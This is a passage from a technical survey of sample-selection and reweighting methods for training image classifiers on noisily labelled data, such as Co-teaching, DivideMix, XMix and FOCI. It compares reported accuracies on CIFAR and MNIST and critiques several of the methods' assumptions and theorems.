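Under symmetric noise, most of the gain comes from the small-loss rule. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, MentorNet beats ordinary training by 22 points, and Co-teaching adds another 3. Under pair noise on CIFAR-10, MentorNet gains only 9 points and Co-teaching adds 14 more. On MNIST with pair noise, MentorNet's results had a standard deviation of 4.5 points between runs, compared with 0.2 for Co-teaching, as one would expect if a single network amplifies its early chance errors.

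On MNIST, Co-teaching matched MentorNet's label precision under symmetric noise and beat it under pair noise. Decoupling's precision was the same as that of ordinary training, as the argument about disagreement predicts. Its test accuracy on MNIST at 50% symmetric noise was still 15 points higher, probably because networks that rarely update have fewer chances to memorise wrong labels.

The matrix correction beat Co-teaching at 20% symmetric noise on all three datasets, by almost 8 points on CIFAR-100. It learns from every example, while Co-teaching discards a fifth of them. Under 45% pair noise, the matrix correction failed. Its accuracy on MNIST was 0.2%, so far below chance that the network must have been systematically wrong. When 55% of a class's labels are correct and 45% name one wrong class, a small error in the estimated matrix can give the wrong class the larger share, and the network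 then learns to predict that class.

*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods again on CIFAR-100 with a seven-layer network, and also averaged results over the last ten epochs. JoCoR, a 2020 method, selects small-loss examples with a joint loss that also pushes the two networks to agree.

| Method | 20% symmetric | 50% symmetric | 80% symmetric |
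|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.1% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Decoupling | 33.1% | 15.3% | 3.9% |
| Co-teaching | 43.7% | 35.0% | 15.2% |
| Co-teaching+ | 49.3% | 40.0% | 13.4% |
| JoCoR | 53.0% | 43.5% | 15.5% |

Co-teaching+ keeps the two networks different and JoCoR trains them to agree, yet both improve on Co-teaching at 20% and 50% noise. The original explanation, that Co-teaching works because its networks differ, is therefore at best incomplete. Sun and colleagues tracked training accuracy on a version of CIFAR-100 that includes images from outside the label set. Co-teaching fitted the clean examples better than its competitors but still overfitted the noisy ones, so the second network slows the feedback between selection errors and training but does not stop it.

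### Choosing how many examples to drop

Co-teaching needs the noise rate to set τ. When the rate is unknown, Han and colleagues suggest estimating it from a validation set. They also tested wrong values of τ. The table shows final MNIST accuracy for τ from 0.5 to 1.5 times the true noise rate.

| Noise | τ = 0.5 × rate | 0.75 × rate | 1 × rate | 1.25 × rate | 1.5 × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
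| 45% pair | 66.7% | 77.9% | 87.6% | 97.9% | 69.5% |
| 50% symmetric | 75.9% | 82.0% | 91.3% | 98.6% | 79.4% |
| 20% symmetric | 94.9% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 99.4% |

The true noise rate is not the best setting of τ in any row. Raising τ to 1.25 times the noise rate adds 7 points at 50% symmetric noise and 10 at 45% pair noise. Part of the gain comes from allowing for variation in the number of clean examples per batch. At 50% noise with τ = 0.625, Co-teaching keeps 48 of 128 examples, and only about one batch in 500 has fewer than 48 clean ones. The rest of the gain presumably comes from dropping flipped examples with losses just below the old cut-off.

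At 20% noise, Co-teaching with either of the larger drop rates also beats the matrix correction, which reaches 98.8%. So at least on MNIST, Co-teaching lost the main comparison because of the drop rate used there. But Han and colleagues found this by measuring test accuracy, which a practitioner can't do without clean labels.

Setting τ too low hurts training because the method selects too many wrong labels. When the true noise rate is 50% and τ is half that, the method keeps 96 examples per batch. At most about 64 of them are clean, so at least about a third of the selected labels are wrong. The collapse at 1.5 times the true rate is harder to explain. Han and colleagues attribute it to a lack of training data, but a quarter of MNIST is still 15,000 images. Final accuracies just under 80% and 70%, with almost no variation between runs, would fit networks that never learned two or three of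 the ten digits because the rule always dropped them.

### DivideMix: fitting the cut-off and reusing the rejects

Co-teaching discards the examples it rejects, and its cut-off is based on a guess about the noise rate. *DivideMix* changes both. After a warm-up of 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 30 on CIFAR-100, it computes the loss of every training example at the start of each epoch and fits a mixture of two Gaussian distributions to these losses. The component with the lower mean represents clean examples, and an example's clean probability w is the probability that it belongs to this component.

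For example, suppose the fit gives two equally large components, one with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, the other with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2. An example with a loss of 0.28 then has w = 0.59, and one with a loss of 0.30 has w = 0.45. DivideMix normally keeps the label if w is at least 0.5, so the cut-off falls at a loss of about 0.29, without anyone having to specify how many labels are wrong. Dividing the whole dataset at once also avoids the problem of variation between batches.

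Like Co-teaching, DivideMix trains two networks and uses the division from one to train the other. Each network then learns from the two sets as follows:

1. For an example with a kept label, mix the label with the network's own prediction, giving the label the weight w and the prediction 1 − w.
2. For a rejected example, discard the label and average the predictions of both networks over several distorted versions of the image.
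3. Sharpen both kinds of target by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1.
4. Blend random pairs of images, together with their targets, into new training examples.
5. Train with cross-entropy on the blends dominated by a kept example and with squared error on those dominated by a rejected one. A further term discourages the network from putting everything in one class.

If w is 0.8, the label is "cat" and the network gives cat and dog a probability of 0.5 each, the mixed target is 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. Sharpening changes these to 0.988 and 0.012, so a kept label with a fairly high w counts almost fully.

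Under asymmetric noise, DivideMix penalises confident predictions during warm-up by adding Σₖ p(k) log p(k) to the loss, because ten epochs of ordinary training are already too many. The penalty spreads the losses out enough for the mixture to separate them.

DivideMix reaches about 94.5% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 50% of the labels are redrawn at random from all ten classes, which leaves 45% of the labels wrong. Comparing that with Co-teaching's 74.0% would be misleading. Han and colleagues used a nine-layer network and flipped labels only to wrong classes, so 50% of the labels were wrong. In DivideMix's set-up, even ordinary training peaked at 79.4%.

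DivideMix still has a feedback loop, because training on a flipped example in the kept set lowers its loss and makes it more likely to be kept again. *SemiNLL* (2020) points out that wrong divisions also do damage for a whole epoch, since DivideMix keeps the division fixed for that long. It proposes dividing each batch just before training on it, which gives a more up-to-date estimate but makes the division depend on the batch again.

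The method also rejects hard clean examples. *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DivideMix's selection on CIFAR-10 at a nominal 20% noise has a label precision of 99.3% but a recall of 84.5%. About 41,000 labels are correct at this noise rate, so DivideMix rejects over 6,000 correctly labelled images. It still trains on these images but replaces their labels with the networks' guesses, which are least reliable on hard images.

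### Replacing the loss of a single epoch

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to recover correctly labelled examples that the small-loss rule discards, using more evidence than a single loss value. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) adds a second check to existing selection methods, which raises their recall while maintaining precision. The paper also reports that the small-loss rule is less effective on human labelling errors than on symmetric noise.

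#### Four memories per example

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ChronoSelect*, use the history of each example's predictions. Storing every epoch would take too much space, so the method keeps four running averages per example for each of two versions of the image, one weakly and one strongly distorted. At epoch t, the fourth average moves towards the newest prediction p(t), and each of the others moves towards the old value of the next one:

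m₄(t) = (t − 3)/(t + 1) · m₄(t − 1) + 4/(t + 1) · p(t)

mⱼ(t) = (t + 1 − j)/(t + 1) · mⱼ(t − 1) + j/(t + 1) · mⱼ₊₁(t − 1), for j = 1, 2, 3

The weights centre the four averages at about 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the training so far, which at epoch 100 means around epochs 20, 40, 60 and 80.

An example counts as clean if its loss falls from each average to the next for both versions of the image and the two versions agree on the predicted class in all four. If the losses fall but the predictions don't always agree, it counts as a boundary example. All remaining examples count as noisy. The method uses cross-entropy for clean examples and generalised cross-entropy for boundary examples. For noisy examples, it ignores the label and only trains two networks to make similar predictions. It doesn't require tuning a threshold or supplying the noise rate.

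The falling-loss rule can accept a flipped example as clean, because the loss of a flipped example also falls steadily while a network is memorising it. ChronoSelect relies on keeping the labels of such examples out of training from early on. The rule can also reject an easy clean example, because its loss may reach its floor and then fluctuate slightly, which breaks the required order.

The paper's stability theorem is also too strong as stated. According to the theorem, if every prediction is within ε of its final value, the averages are off by at most about 4ε/(t + 1). But if all predictions are off by the same amount, their averages are off by that amount too, however long training lasts. The bound does hold for a disturbance in a single epoch.

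The experiments support using the boundary group. Wang, Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with 40% label noise that depended on the individual image. Treating all labels as clean gave 49.1% accuracy, and training on the clean group alone gave 71.2%. Adding the noisy group without labels raised this to 73.9%, and adding the boundary group raised it to 78.3%. Under 80% symmetric noise, ChronoSelect reached 58.8%, slightly below DivideMix's 59.7%.

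#### A score that means the same in every batch

Sun and colleagues object to Co-teaching's fixed drop rate per batch, and also to the extra pass through the whole dataset that DivideMix needs before every epoch. Their method, Jo-SNC, scores each example by one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the prediction and the label, a distance that always lies between 0 and 1. For an example whose label has probability p, and leaving out a small smoothing of the labels, the score works out to

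½ [(1 + p) log₂(1 + p) − p log₂ p]

This score is 0.14 at p = 0.05, 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.97 at p = 0.95. It depends only on p and rises with it, so it ranks examples exactly as the cross-entropy loss does. Its advantage is that it is bounded, which makes a common threshold practical. Jo-SNC sets a threshold for each class, using a moving average of the class's mean score, and applies it batch by batch.

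An example can also pass if its ten nearest neighbours all share its label and have a high average score. Under heavy symmetric noise this almost never happens. With half of the CIFAR-100 labels redrawn, about 50.5% are correct, so even if all ten neighbours belong to the right class, they all have the correct label for about one image in a thousand. At 20% noise the figure is about one in nine.

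In the seven-layer comparison above, Jo-SNC reached 65.5%, 59.9% and 43.5% at the three noise rates, far ahead of Co-teaching and JoCoR. It also relabels rejected images and adds three terms to the loss, so the score and thresholds alone don't account for the lead.

#### When the replacement label is also wrong

DivideMix and related methods give the network's own prediction more weight the less reliable the given label appears. Fan and Li (2026) object in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* that doubt about a label is not evidence that the prediction is correct, since the prediction comes from a network trained on the same noisy data.

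To measure the damage at different depths of the network, they checked whether the internal features of the flipped CIFAR-10 examples, at 50% symmetric noise, were closer to the centre of the true class or to that of the wrong class given by the label. In the first of four blocks of layers, 29.0% of the flipped examples were closer to the wrong class. In the last block, 99.7% were.

Their method, TRACE, scores the label and the prediction separately. The label gets a weight a, which combines its loss, the stability of the example's features across layers and the agreement of two networks. The prediction gets the weight (1 − a)s, where s is its highest class probability. If a = 0.1 and s = 0.3, the prediction gets a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.9, so the example counts for less overall.

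On CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, TRACE raised the final accuracy of its base method, RoLR, from 74.7% to 76.2%. Scoring the labels better accounted for 0.7 points of this. When Fan and Li switched on only the separate score for predictions, which is the paper's main idea, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 76.1%, so that idea accounts for only a small part of the gain.

#### Neighbours in label-free features

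XMix uses DINOv2, an image network pretrained without labels, to find the ten images most similar to each training image, so the noisy labels can't have corrupted the matches. When the loss-based selection accepts an image, XMix also accepts any of these neighbours with the same label. For the class with the fewest selected images, it searches twenty neighbours instead of ten. It relabels rejected images using the predictions for their neighbours.

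The table compares DivideMix with and without these additions on CIFAR-10.

| Nominal symmetric noise | DivideMix precision | DivideMix recall | DivideMix accuracy | With XMix: precision | With XMix: recall | With XMix: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.3% | 84.5% | 96.1% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 94.9% | 85.3% | 94.6% | 87.4% | 99.9% | 96.1% |
| 80% | 80.3% | 52.7% | 93.2% | 65.8% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
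| 90% | 38.6% | 77.0% | 76.0% | 25.6% | 99.2% | 91.2% |
| 95% | 21.5% | 72.5% | 51.3% | 16.4% | 98.5% | 85.2% |

XMix lowers label precision but raises accuracy at every noise rate. Li and colleagues conclude that recall matters more than precision under severe noise. At 90% noise, though, the figures imply that XMix selects about 37,000 of the 50,000 images and that three quarters of those have wrong labels, not much less than the 81% in the full set. The wrong labels are spread evenly over the classes, so they partly cancel out, as they wouldn't under pair noise. This may be why a network can still learn from such a set.

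Li and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the strength of the pretrained features. With features from SimCLR, an older label-free method, accuracy at 90% noise fell from 91.2% to 87.2%, still well above the 76.0% of plain DivideMix.

### Where the CIFAR results stand

The next table lists recent test accuracies for 18-layer networks. ProMix (2023) enlarges the selected set step by step, and ANNE (2025) selects examples partly by their nearest neighbours. The figures for DivideMix, ProMix and XMix come from Li and colleagues.

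| Method | CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 94.6% | 93.2% | 91.7% | 74.6% | 60.2% | 55.1% |
| ChronoSelect | – | – | – | 75.2% | 58.8% | 76.3% |
| ANNE with TRACE | 96.6% | 95.9% | 96.4% | 78.8% | 74.2% | 67.2% |
| ProMix | 97.4% | 95.5% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 69.4% | 76.2% |
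| ProMix with XMix | 97.4% | 96.3% | 96.6% | 80.3% | 75.2% | 76.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the methods since DivideMix differ by about a point, too little to rank them when their protocols differ. For example, Fan and Li average over the last ten epochs, while XMix with ProMix trains for 600 epochs and starts with pretrained features. The differences are larger on CIFAR-100. Under asymmetric noise, ChronoSelect is 21 points ahead of DivideMix and 9 ahead of ANNE with TRACE, but it trails both at 80% symmetric noise. XMix adds almost nothing to ProMix at 50% symmetric noise, but it adds 6 points at 80% and 25 points at 90%, from 42.9% to 68.0%.

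### Do the newer methods still need the noise rate?

Most of the newer methods no longer take the noise rate as an input, but their other settings often depend on it. DivideMix uses a small validation set to choose the weight of its loss on rejected examples from four values, and raises its threshold for w from 0.5 to 0.6 at 90% noise. Jo-SNC computes its thresholds from the data, but Sun and colleagues set its moving-average coefficient to 0.995 for 20% symmetric noise, 0.925 for 80% and 0.975 otherwise. A user who doesn't know the noise rate wouldn't know which value to pick. ChronoSelect comes closest to avoiding this dependence, with loss weights fixed at 1 and 0.1.

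XMix estimates the noise rate from each image's neighbours. If similar images belong to the same class, the share of neighbours with matching labels falls as the noise rises. The simplest estimate treats the image's own label as correct, which makes the estimated noise rate too high. At a nominal 50% noise with ten classes, 55% of the labels are correct, and two images of the same class have matching labels with probability 0.55² + 0.45²/9, or about 0.33. XMix also counts the image as its own match, which raises the average share to 0.39 with ten neighbours. The simple formula converts this share to a noise rate of 68%.

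Li and colleagues correct the bias with a quadratic curve, which they fitted to CIFAR-10 with known amounts of noise and then reused on other datasets. They use the estimate only to place a dataset in one of a few ranges, such as low, moderate, high or extreme, each with its own selection settings, and don't claim to recover the exact rate. They report that the underlying methods are much more sensitive to the choice of range than to the exact rate within it.

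## Combining loss and uncertainty: the FOCI experiments

Active Bias gives more weight to examples with unstable predictions, Co-teaching trains only on low-loss examples, and hard example mining favours high-loss examples. Each has beaten ordinary training in some settings. Shin and colleagues tracked the loss and uncertainty of clean and flipped examples to find out how such contradictory strategies could all work, and designed FOCI based on the results.

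### Sorting examples by loss and variance

Shin and colleagues trained a 25-layer DenseNet, a compact convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with 40% label noise. Their asymmetric noise swaps labels between two classes, so it behaves like pair noise. They compared several definitions of uncertainty, and the variance of the given label's predicted probability over the last 15 epochs best separated clean from flipped examples.

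They then sorted the examples into four groups by loss and variance. They counted the 60% with the lowest losses as low-loss and the other 40% as high-loss, and split the variances in the same proportions. The groups changed little after epoch 10, so the main results are for epoch 50.

The table shows what these cut-offs would give in two extreme cases for 1,000 examples, 400 of them flipped. In the first, every flipped example has a higher loss and a lower variance than every clean one. In the second, neither measure carries any information about which examples are flipped.

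| Group | Perfect separation: clean | Perfect separation: flipped | No information: clean | No information: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss, low variance | 200 | 0 | 216 | 144 |
| Low loss, high variance | 400 | 0 | 144 | 96 |
| High loss, low variance | 0 | 400 | 144 | 96 |
| High loss, high variance | 0 | 0 | 96 | 64 |

The results with symmetric noise resembled the first case. Most flipped examples had a high loss and a variance near zero, because the network kept giving the flipped labels a very small probability. Most clean examples had a low loss and a somewhat higher variance. Favouring easy examples therefore shifts weight towards clean labels, and so does favouring uncertain ones.

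Asymmetric noise was closer to the second case, with clean and flipped examples spread fairly evenly over the four groups. In the ten-class example used for AUM, clean examples have a loss of 0.5, while flipped examples have a loss of 3.1 under symmetric noise but only 0.9 under pair noise. Small fluctuations during training can hide the smaller difference under pair noise.

Shin and colleagues based FOCI on the finding that only a minority of the low-loss, high-variance examples were flipped. That alone is weak evidence, since at 40% noise flipped examples would also be a minority in a randomly chosen group.

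Mislabelled texts in *Dataset Cartography* resembled the flipped examples under symmetric noise, but hard, correctly labelled examples can look the same. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), a deliberately weak model was confidently wrong about some sentence pairs. These pairs, which the paper calls its most interesting group, fell into the same region as the mislabelled texts.

### FOCI's weights and its zeroing rule

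FOCI starts with a warm-up of 25 epochs out of 100. After that, it computes a score for each example from the current probability of its label and the variance of that probability over the last q = 15 epochs:

score = √( pₜ(ỹ) · Var[pₜ₋₁₄(ỹ), …, pₜ(ỹ)] )

The first factor favours easy examples and the second favours uncertain ones. FOCI rescales the scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, passes them through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−s)), and divides the results by a constant so that the weights average 1. The sigmoid keeps the differences in weight moderate. An example one standard deviation above the average score gets 2.7 times the weight of one a standard deviation below it.

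The table applies the formula to the cats and the mislabelled dog from the earlier sections, with made-up histories.

| Image labelled "cat" | Current probability of "cat" | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Curled-up cat, alternating between 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Dog, not memorised | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Dog, memorised seven epochs ago | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

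The formula scores the curled-up cat above the dog, as intended, until the network memorises the dog's label. The dog then has a low loss and a high variance, and gets the highest score in the table.

A separate rule sets the weight of suspected flipped examples to zero. It measures how much the predicted class varied over the last 15 epochs:

inconsistency = −(1/log q) Σₖ F(k) log F(k)

where F(k) is the share of those epochs in which the network predicted class k. The measure is 0 if the prediction never changed. One deviating epoch out of 15 gives 0.09 and two give 0.145 or more, so the threshold of 0.1 tolerates exactly one. The rule treats examples as follows:

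| Predictions over 15 epochs | Loss within the batch | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent, same as the label | Any | From the formula |
| Consistent, different from the label | Any | Zero |
| Inconsistent | Among the lowest 60% | From the formula |
| Inconsistent | Among the highest 40% | Zero |

Suppose the network predicts "bird" for a photograph of a bird in 12 of 15 epochs and "airplane" in the other three. Because these predictions are inconsistent, the loss determines whether the photograph stays in training. If its label is "airplane", it probably has a high loss and gets a weight of zero, but if its label is "bird", it probably stays. The share of high-loss examples equals the noise rate, so FOCI needs that rate as an input. Shin and colleagues suggest estimating it by cross-validation.

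The rule adapts an idea from *SELFIE* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2019). *SELFIE* trains the network on low-loss examples and also relabels examples with consistent predictions, using the class the network predicts most often. FOCI drops an example whose consistent predictions contradict its label, which loses the image but avoids training on a wrong replacement label.

### Co-teaching and Active Bias under one protocol

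The table gives test accuracy at the last epoch with 40% asymmetric noise, averaged over three runs of the same DenseNet without data augmentation.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Active Bias | Co-teaching | SELFIE | FOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.8% | 78.0% | 83.7% | 84.9% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.3% | 50.3% | 47.3% | 52.8% | 59.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 30.8% | 33.2% | 30.3% | 36.1% | 37.6% |

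Co-teaching beats Active Bias by almost 6 points on CIFAR-10 but trails it by 3 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Those two datasets have a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, so discarding 40% of the images probably lowers accuracy more there.

Co-teaching's lead on CIFAR-10 also depends on the type of noise. When symmetric noise replaced 10 of the 40 percentage points of asymmetric noise, Active Bias rose to 84.9% and Co-teaching fell to 80.6%. With "nearest" noise on CIFAR-100, which moves labels to classes that a pretrained network confuses, the two were about equal, at 54.8% for Active Bias and 55.9% for Co-teaching. Under purely symmetric noise, Co-teaching did better than Active Bias in every comparison by Kong and colleagues.

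Whether Co-teaching even beats ordinary training depends on the set-up. *Co-learning* (2021) reports that Co-teaching reached 74.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, below the 76.3% of ordinary training, whereas Shin and colleagues found Co-teaching 12 points ahead.

FOCI did best on all three datasets, but the comparison was somewhat unfavourable to SELFIE. SELFIE normally restarts training to refine its results, and Shin and colleagues left out the restarts so that every method trained for the same number of epochs. FOCI's lead over SELFIE shrank in some harder tests on CIFAR-100. With 70% noise, 50 points of it symmetric, FOCI scored 42.0% and SELFIE 41.5%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

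For symmetric noise, Shin and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. At a nominal 40% noise rate, FOCI reached 74.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 73.9% for the best earlier method in their comparison. On CIFAR-10, the warm-up took 250 of the 300 epochs. FOCI's weights were active only for the last 50, so its 94.1% accuracy there comes mostly from ordinary training with mixup.

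All these accuracies are now out of date. The recent methods in the previous section reach about 76% on CIFAR-100 at 40% asymmetric noise with 18-layer networks, compared with FOCI's 59.5%. They use larger networks, data augmentation and relabelling, so the difference doesn't measure the quality of the selection rules alone.

### How much the zeroing rule explains

To test the weight formula, Shin and colleagues replaced it with simpler alternatives on CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise.

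| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.3% |
| FOCI with equal weights | 57.1% |
| FOCI favouring low loss only | 52.4% |
| FOCI favouring high uncertainty only | 55.7% |
| FOCI favouring both | 59.5% |

The version with equal weights beats ordinary training by almost 12 points, although it doesn't favor easy or uncertain examples. The zeroing rule must be the reason, because without it this version would be the same as ordinary training, both during and after the warm-up, and should score about 45%. The rule therefore accounts for 11.8 points of FOCI's 14.2-point gain, and the combined weights account for the other 2.4. This is an inference, because Shin and colleagues report no run with the rule switched off, so their results don't show how the weights would do without it.

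The 2.4-point difference is also less certain than the 11.8-point one. The standard deviation between runs was about 1 point, with three runs per setting. Changing the history length lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 1.9 points, and a shorter or longer warm-up lowered it by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

Weighting by loss alone and weighting by variance alone both did worse than equal weights. Once the rule has removed most of the suspected flips, favouring low loss may mainly give more weight to examples the network already fits well, and favouring high variance may give more weight to flipped examples that the network is memorising. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them.

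With an inconsistency threshold of 0, even one deviating epoch made an example inconsistent, and FOCI's accuracy fell to 55.9%. With a threshold of 0.3, accuracy was 59.3%, almost the same as with the standard 0.1. At 0.3, a history that switches between only two classes never counts as inconsistent, since its measure can't exceed 0.26. For such examples, the rule then depends only on whether the predicted class matches the label. That check seems to contribute most to the accuracy, and it uses neither the loss nor the variance of the probabilities.

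### Larger networks and the failure of Active Bias

Shin and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with three other architectures.

| Network | Ordinary training | Active Bias | Co-teaching | SELFIE | FOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, 25 layers | 45.3% | 50.3% | 47.3% | 52.8% | 59.5% |
| VGG-19 | 35.4% | 31.4% | 35.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |
| ResNet50 | 29.8% | 28.2% | 32.6% | 32.8% | 35.9% |
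| MobileNetV2 | 32.9% | 38.1% | 31.9% | 35.1% | 39.1% |

Active Bias gained 5 points on DenseNet and MobileNetV2 but lost 4.0 on VGG-19 and 1.6 on ResNet50. The drops are consistent with Chang and colleagues' warning about large networks that fit their training set quickly. Shin and colleagues note that the DenseNet was the smallest of the four networks and that ResNet50 overfitted severely.

FOCI beat ordinary training by 14 points on DenseNet and by 6 to 8 points on the other three networks. On MobileNetV2, it beat Active Bias by only one point. If a large network memorises flipped labels during the warm-up, its predictions already match those labels when FOCI checks them.

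### Uncertainty about the loss itself

*Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses "uncertainty" in a different sense, to refer to the noise in a single loss value. That value is least informative for examples that the method has rarely selected. A high loss on such an example may mean that the label is wrong, or only that the network has hardly trained on that kind of image.

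Their method keeps Co-teaching's two networks and its drop schedule, with a known noise rate, but replaces the current loss with a score based on the last t losses. The version with "soft truncation" computes

score = (1/t) Σᵢ log(1 + ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ²/2) − σ²(t + σ² log(2t)/t²)/(n − σ²)

where n is how often the method selected the example in that period and σ² is a setting. The first term is an average that dampens large values. For losses of 0.5, 0.4, 3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gives 0.74 instead of the ordinary average of 0.92. The second term is a bonus for rarely selected examples. With t = 5 and σ² = 0.1, it lowers the score by 0.56 if n = 1 and by 0.10 if n = 5. An example with a damped average of 0.90 that the method selected once therefore ranks about level with one at 0.45 that it selected every time.

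The bonus gives a clean example from a rare group another chance to be selected. An example with a flipped label, the same losses and the same n gets the same bonus, so Xia and colleagues keep σ² small and tune it on a noisy validation set.

The formula has two problems. When n = 0, the bonus becomes a penalty of about t, which would exclude the examples the method is meant to recover, so an implementation has to count from at least 1. The theorem behind the formula is also false as stated. If the loss is always 3, its variance is zero, and by the theorem the damped average should equal the true mean of 3, but it is 2.14. The score is better understood as a rule of thumb than as a confidence bound.

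Xia and colleagues tested the two parts of the score separately on F-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The figures are test accuracies over the last ten epochs at 40% noise.

| Selection score | MNIST, symmetric | F-MNIST, symmetric | F-MNIST, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current loss (Co-teaching) | 95.6% | 88.8% | 68.1% |
| Ordinary average of losses | 97.8% | 89.1% | 71.0% |
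| Damped average, no bonus | 96.8% | 89.4% | 72.9% |
| Current loss with bonus | 97.1% | 90.8% | 81.0% |
| Damped average with bonus | 98.3% | 91.5% | 83.1% |

The 15-point gain on F-MNIST with asymmetric noise comes mostly from the bonus. The noise affects only three of the ten classes, so "40%" means that 12% of all labels are wrong. If the method drops the nominal 40%, at least 28% of the dataset is discarded despite being correctly labeled, so a rule that brings back neglected examples has many correct ones to recover. Averaging adds less, and on MNIST the ordinary average beat the damped one.

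On CIFAR-10, the damped average with bonus beat Co-teaching by at most 2.2 points across five kinds of noise at rates of 20% and 40%. At 40% noise, the gain was below half a point for every kind except asymmetric noise.

The bonus matters most when some classes are rare. Xia and colleagues cut five of the ten MNIST classes to 1% of their size, leaving them with about 1% of the training images. At 10% asymmetric noise, these classes made up 0.60% of the examples selected by the damped average with bonus and at most 0.13% of those selected by the other methods, and test accuracy was nearly 30 points higher with the damped average and bonus. They didn't compare their method with Active Bias or FOCI.

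### Unstable predictions as a sign of wrong labels

Later methods differ in how they treat examples whose predictions change. FOCI gives extra weight to an example if the probability of its label fluctuates while its loss is low. *Self-Filtering* (2022) uses fluctuation to remove examples. According to Wang and colleagues, it looks for examples that the network once classified in line with their labels and later misclassified. It aims to keep the clean examples near the decision boundary that the small-loss rule would discard.

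*D2ACE* (2026), which deals with images or texts that can carry several labels at once, contradicts FOCI even more directly. It treats frequent changes of prediction as a sign of a wrong label, and it prioritizes labels that have a high loss and for which the network consistently predicts a different answer. FOCI gives such examples zero weight. Under symmetric noise, Shin and colleagues' sorting suggests that D2ACE's priority would select mainly flipped labels. It makes more sense where most labels are correct and the network is wrong when it consistently disagrees with them.

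The two views may apply to different stages of training, like the earlier findings on variance and forgetting. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* counts how often the network's prediction differs from the label. This count depends less on the stage of training than the loss does, and it identified clean examples better. On CIFAR-10 with 40% image-dependent label noise, the F-score (which combines precision and recall) of the loss fell from 0.49 at epoch 10 to 0.29 at epoch 60, even at the best of three cut-offs.

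*Robust Learning by Self-Transition for Handling Noisy Labels* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) introduced MORPH, which uses the loss and the prediction history for separate tasks. It estimates the noise rate by fitting two Gaussian components to the losses. It counts an example as memorised if the most frequent prediction over the last ten epochs matches its label, whether that label is right or wrong. Ordinary training ends when the number of memorised examples reaches the estimated number of clean ones, for example 30,000 of 50,000 at 40% noise. MORPH then trains on the memorised examples and updates the set as the predictions change. An extra loss term encourages the same prediction for an image and a distorted copy of it.

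On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, MORPH reached 73.7% accuracy at its best epoch. Song and colleagues used data augmentation and a wider network than Shin and colleagues, so the 14-point difference from FOCI does not fairly compare the two methods. MORPH also tolerates errors in the estimated noise rate. Shifting the estimate by 10 percentage points in either direction lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 2.6 points.

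## Weights learned from a small clean set

FOCI, Active Bias and the robust losses all assume that sample weights still matter when training ends. There is evidence against this from importance weighting, which gives each group of examples a fixed weight so that a rare group can count as much as a common one. Byrd and Lipton observed in 2019 that the effect of such weights on deep networks faded over the epochs, until the weighted networks did no better than unweighted ones (recounted in Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022, *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*).

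### Why positive weights may not change the end point

Zhai and colleagues proved a general version of this result. It covers any method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training examples and lowers the weighted loss, even if the weights change at every step. In the simplest case, a linear model has more parameters than training examples and learns with the squared loss. Each step then changes the parameters θ by

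θ(t + 1) = θ(t) − η Σᵢ wᵢ(t) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ

where η is the learning rate. The weights only scale the multiples of the inputs xᵢ that training adds to the parameters. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one point that training can reach in this way fits every label. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore ends at that point.

To guarantee that the error reaches zero, Zhai and colleagues assume a small learning rate and sample weights that each converge to a positive constant. They extend the result to very wide fully connected networks, which behave almost like linear models throughout training. The difference between the weighted and unweighted networks' predictions on any new input shrinks as the layers get wider.

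Suppose a linear model trains on three photographs of cats, one of them wrongly labeled "dog". The target is +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". One input is 1 for all three photographs, and each photograph also has its own input that is 1 only for that photograph, such as one for an odd background. For a new cat, only the shared input is 1. The table shows the model's output for the new cat when training starts from zero with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight of 1 on both clean examples.

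| Weight of the flipped example | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

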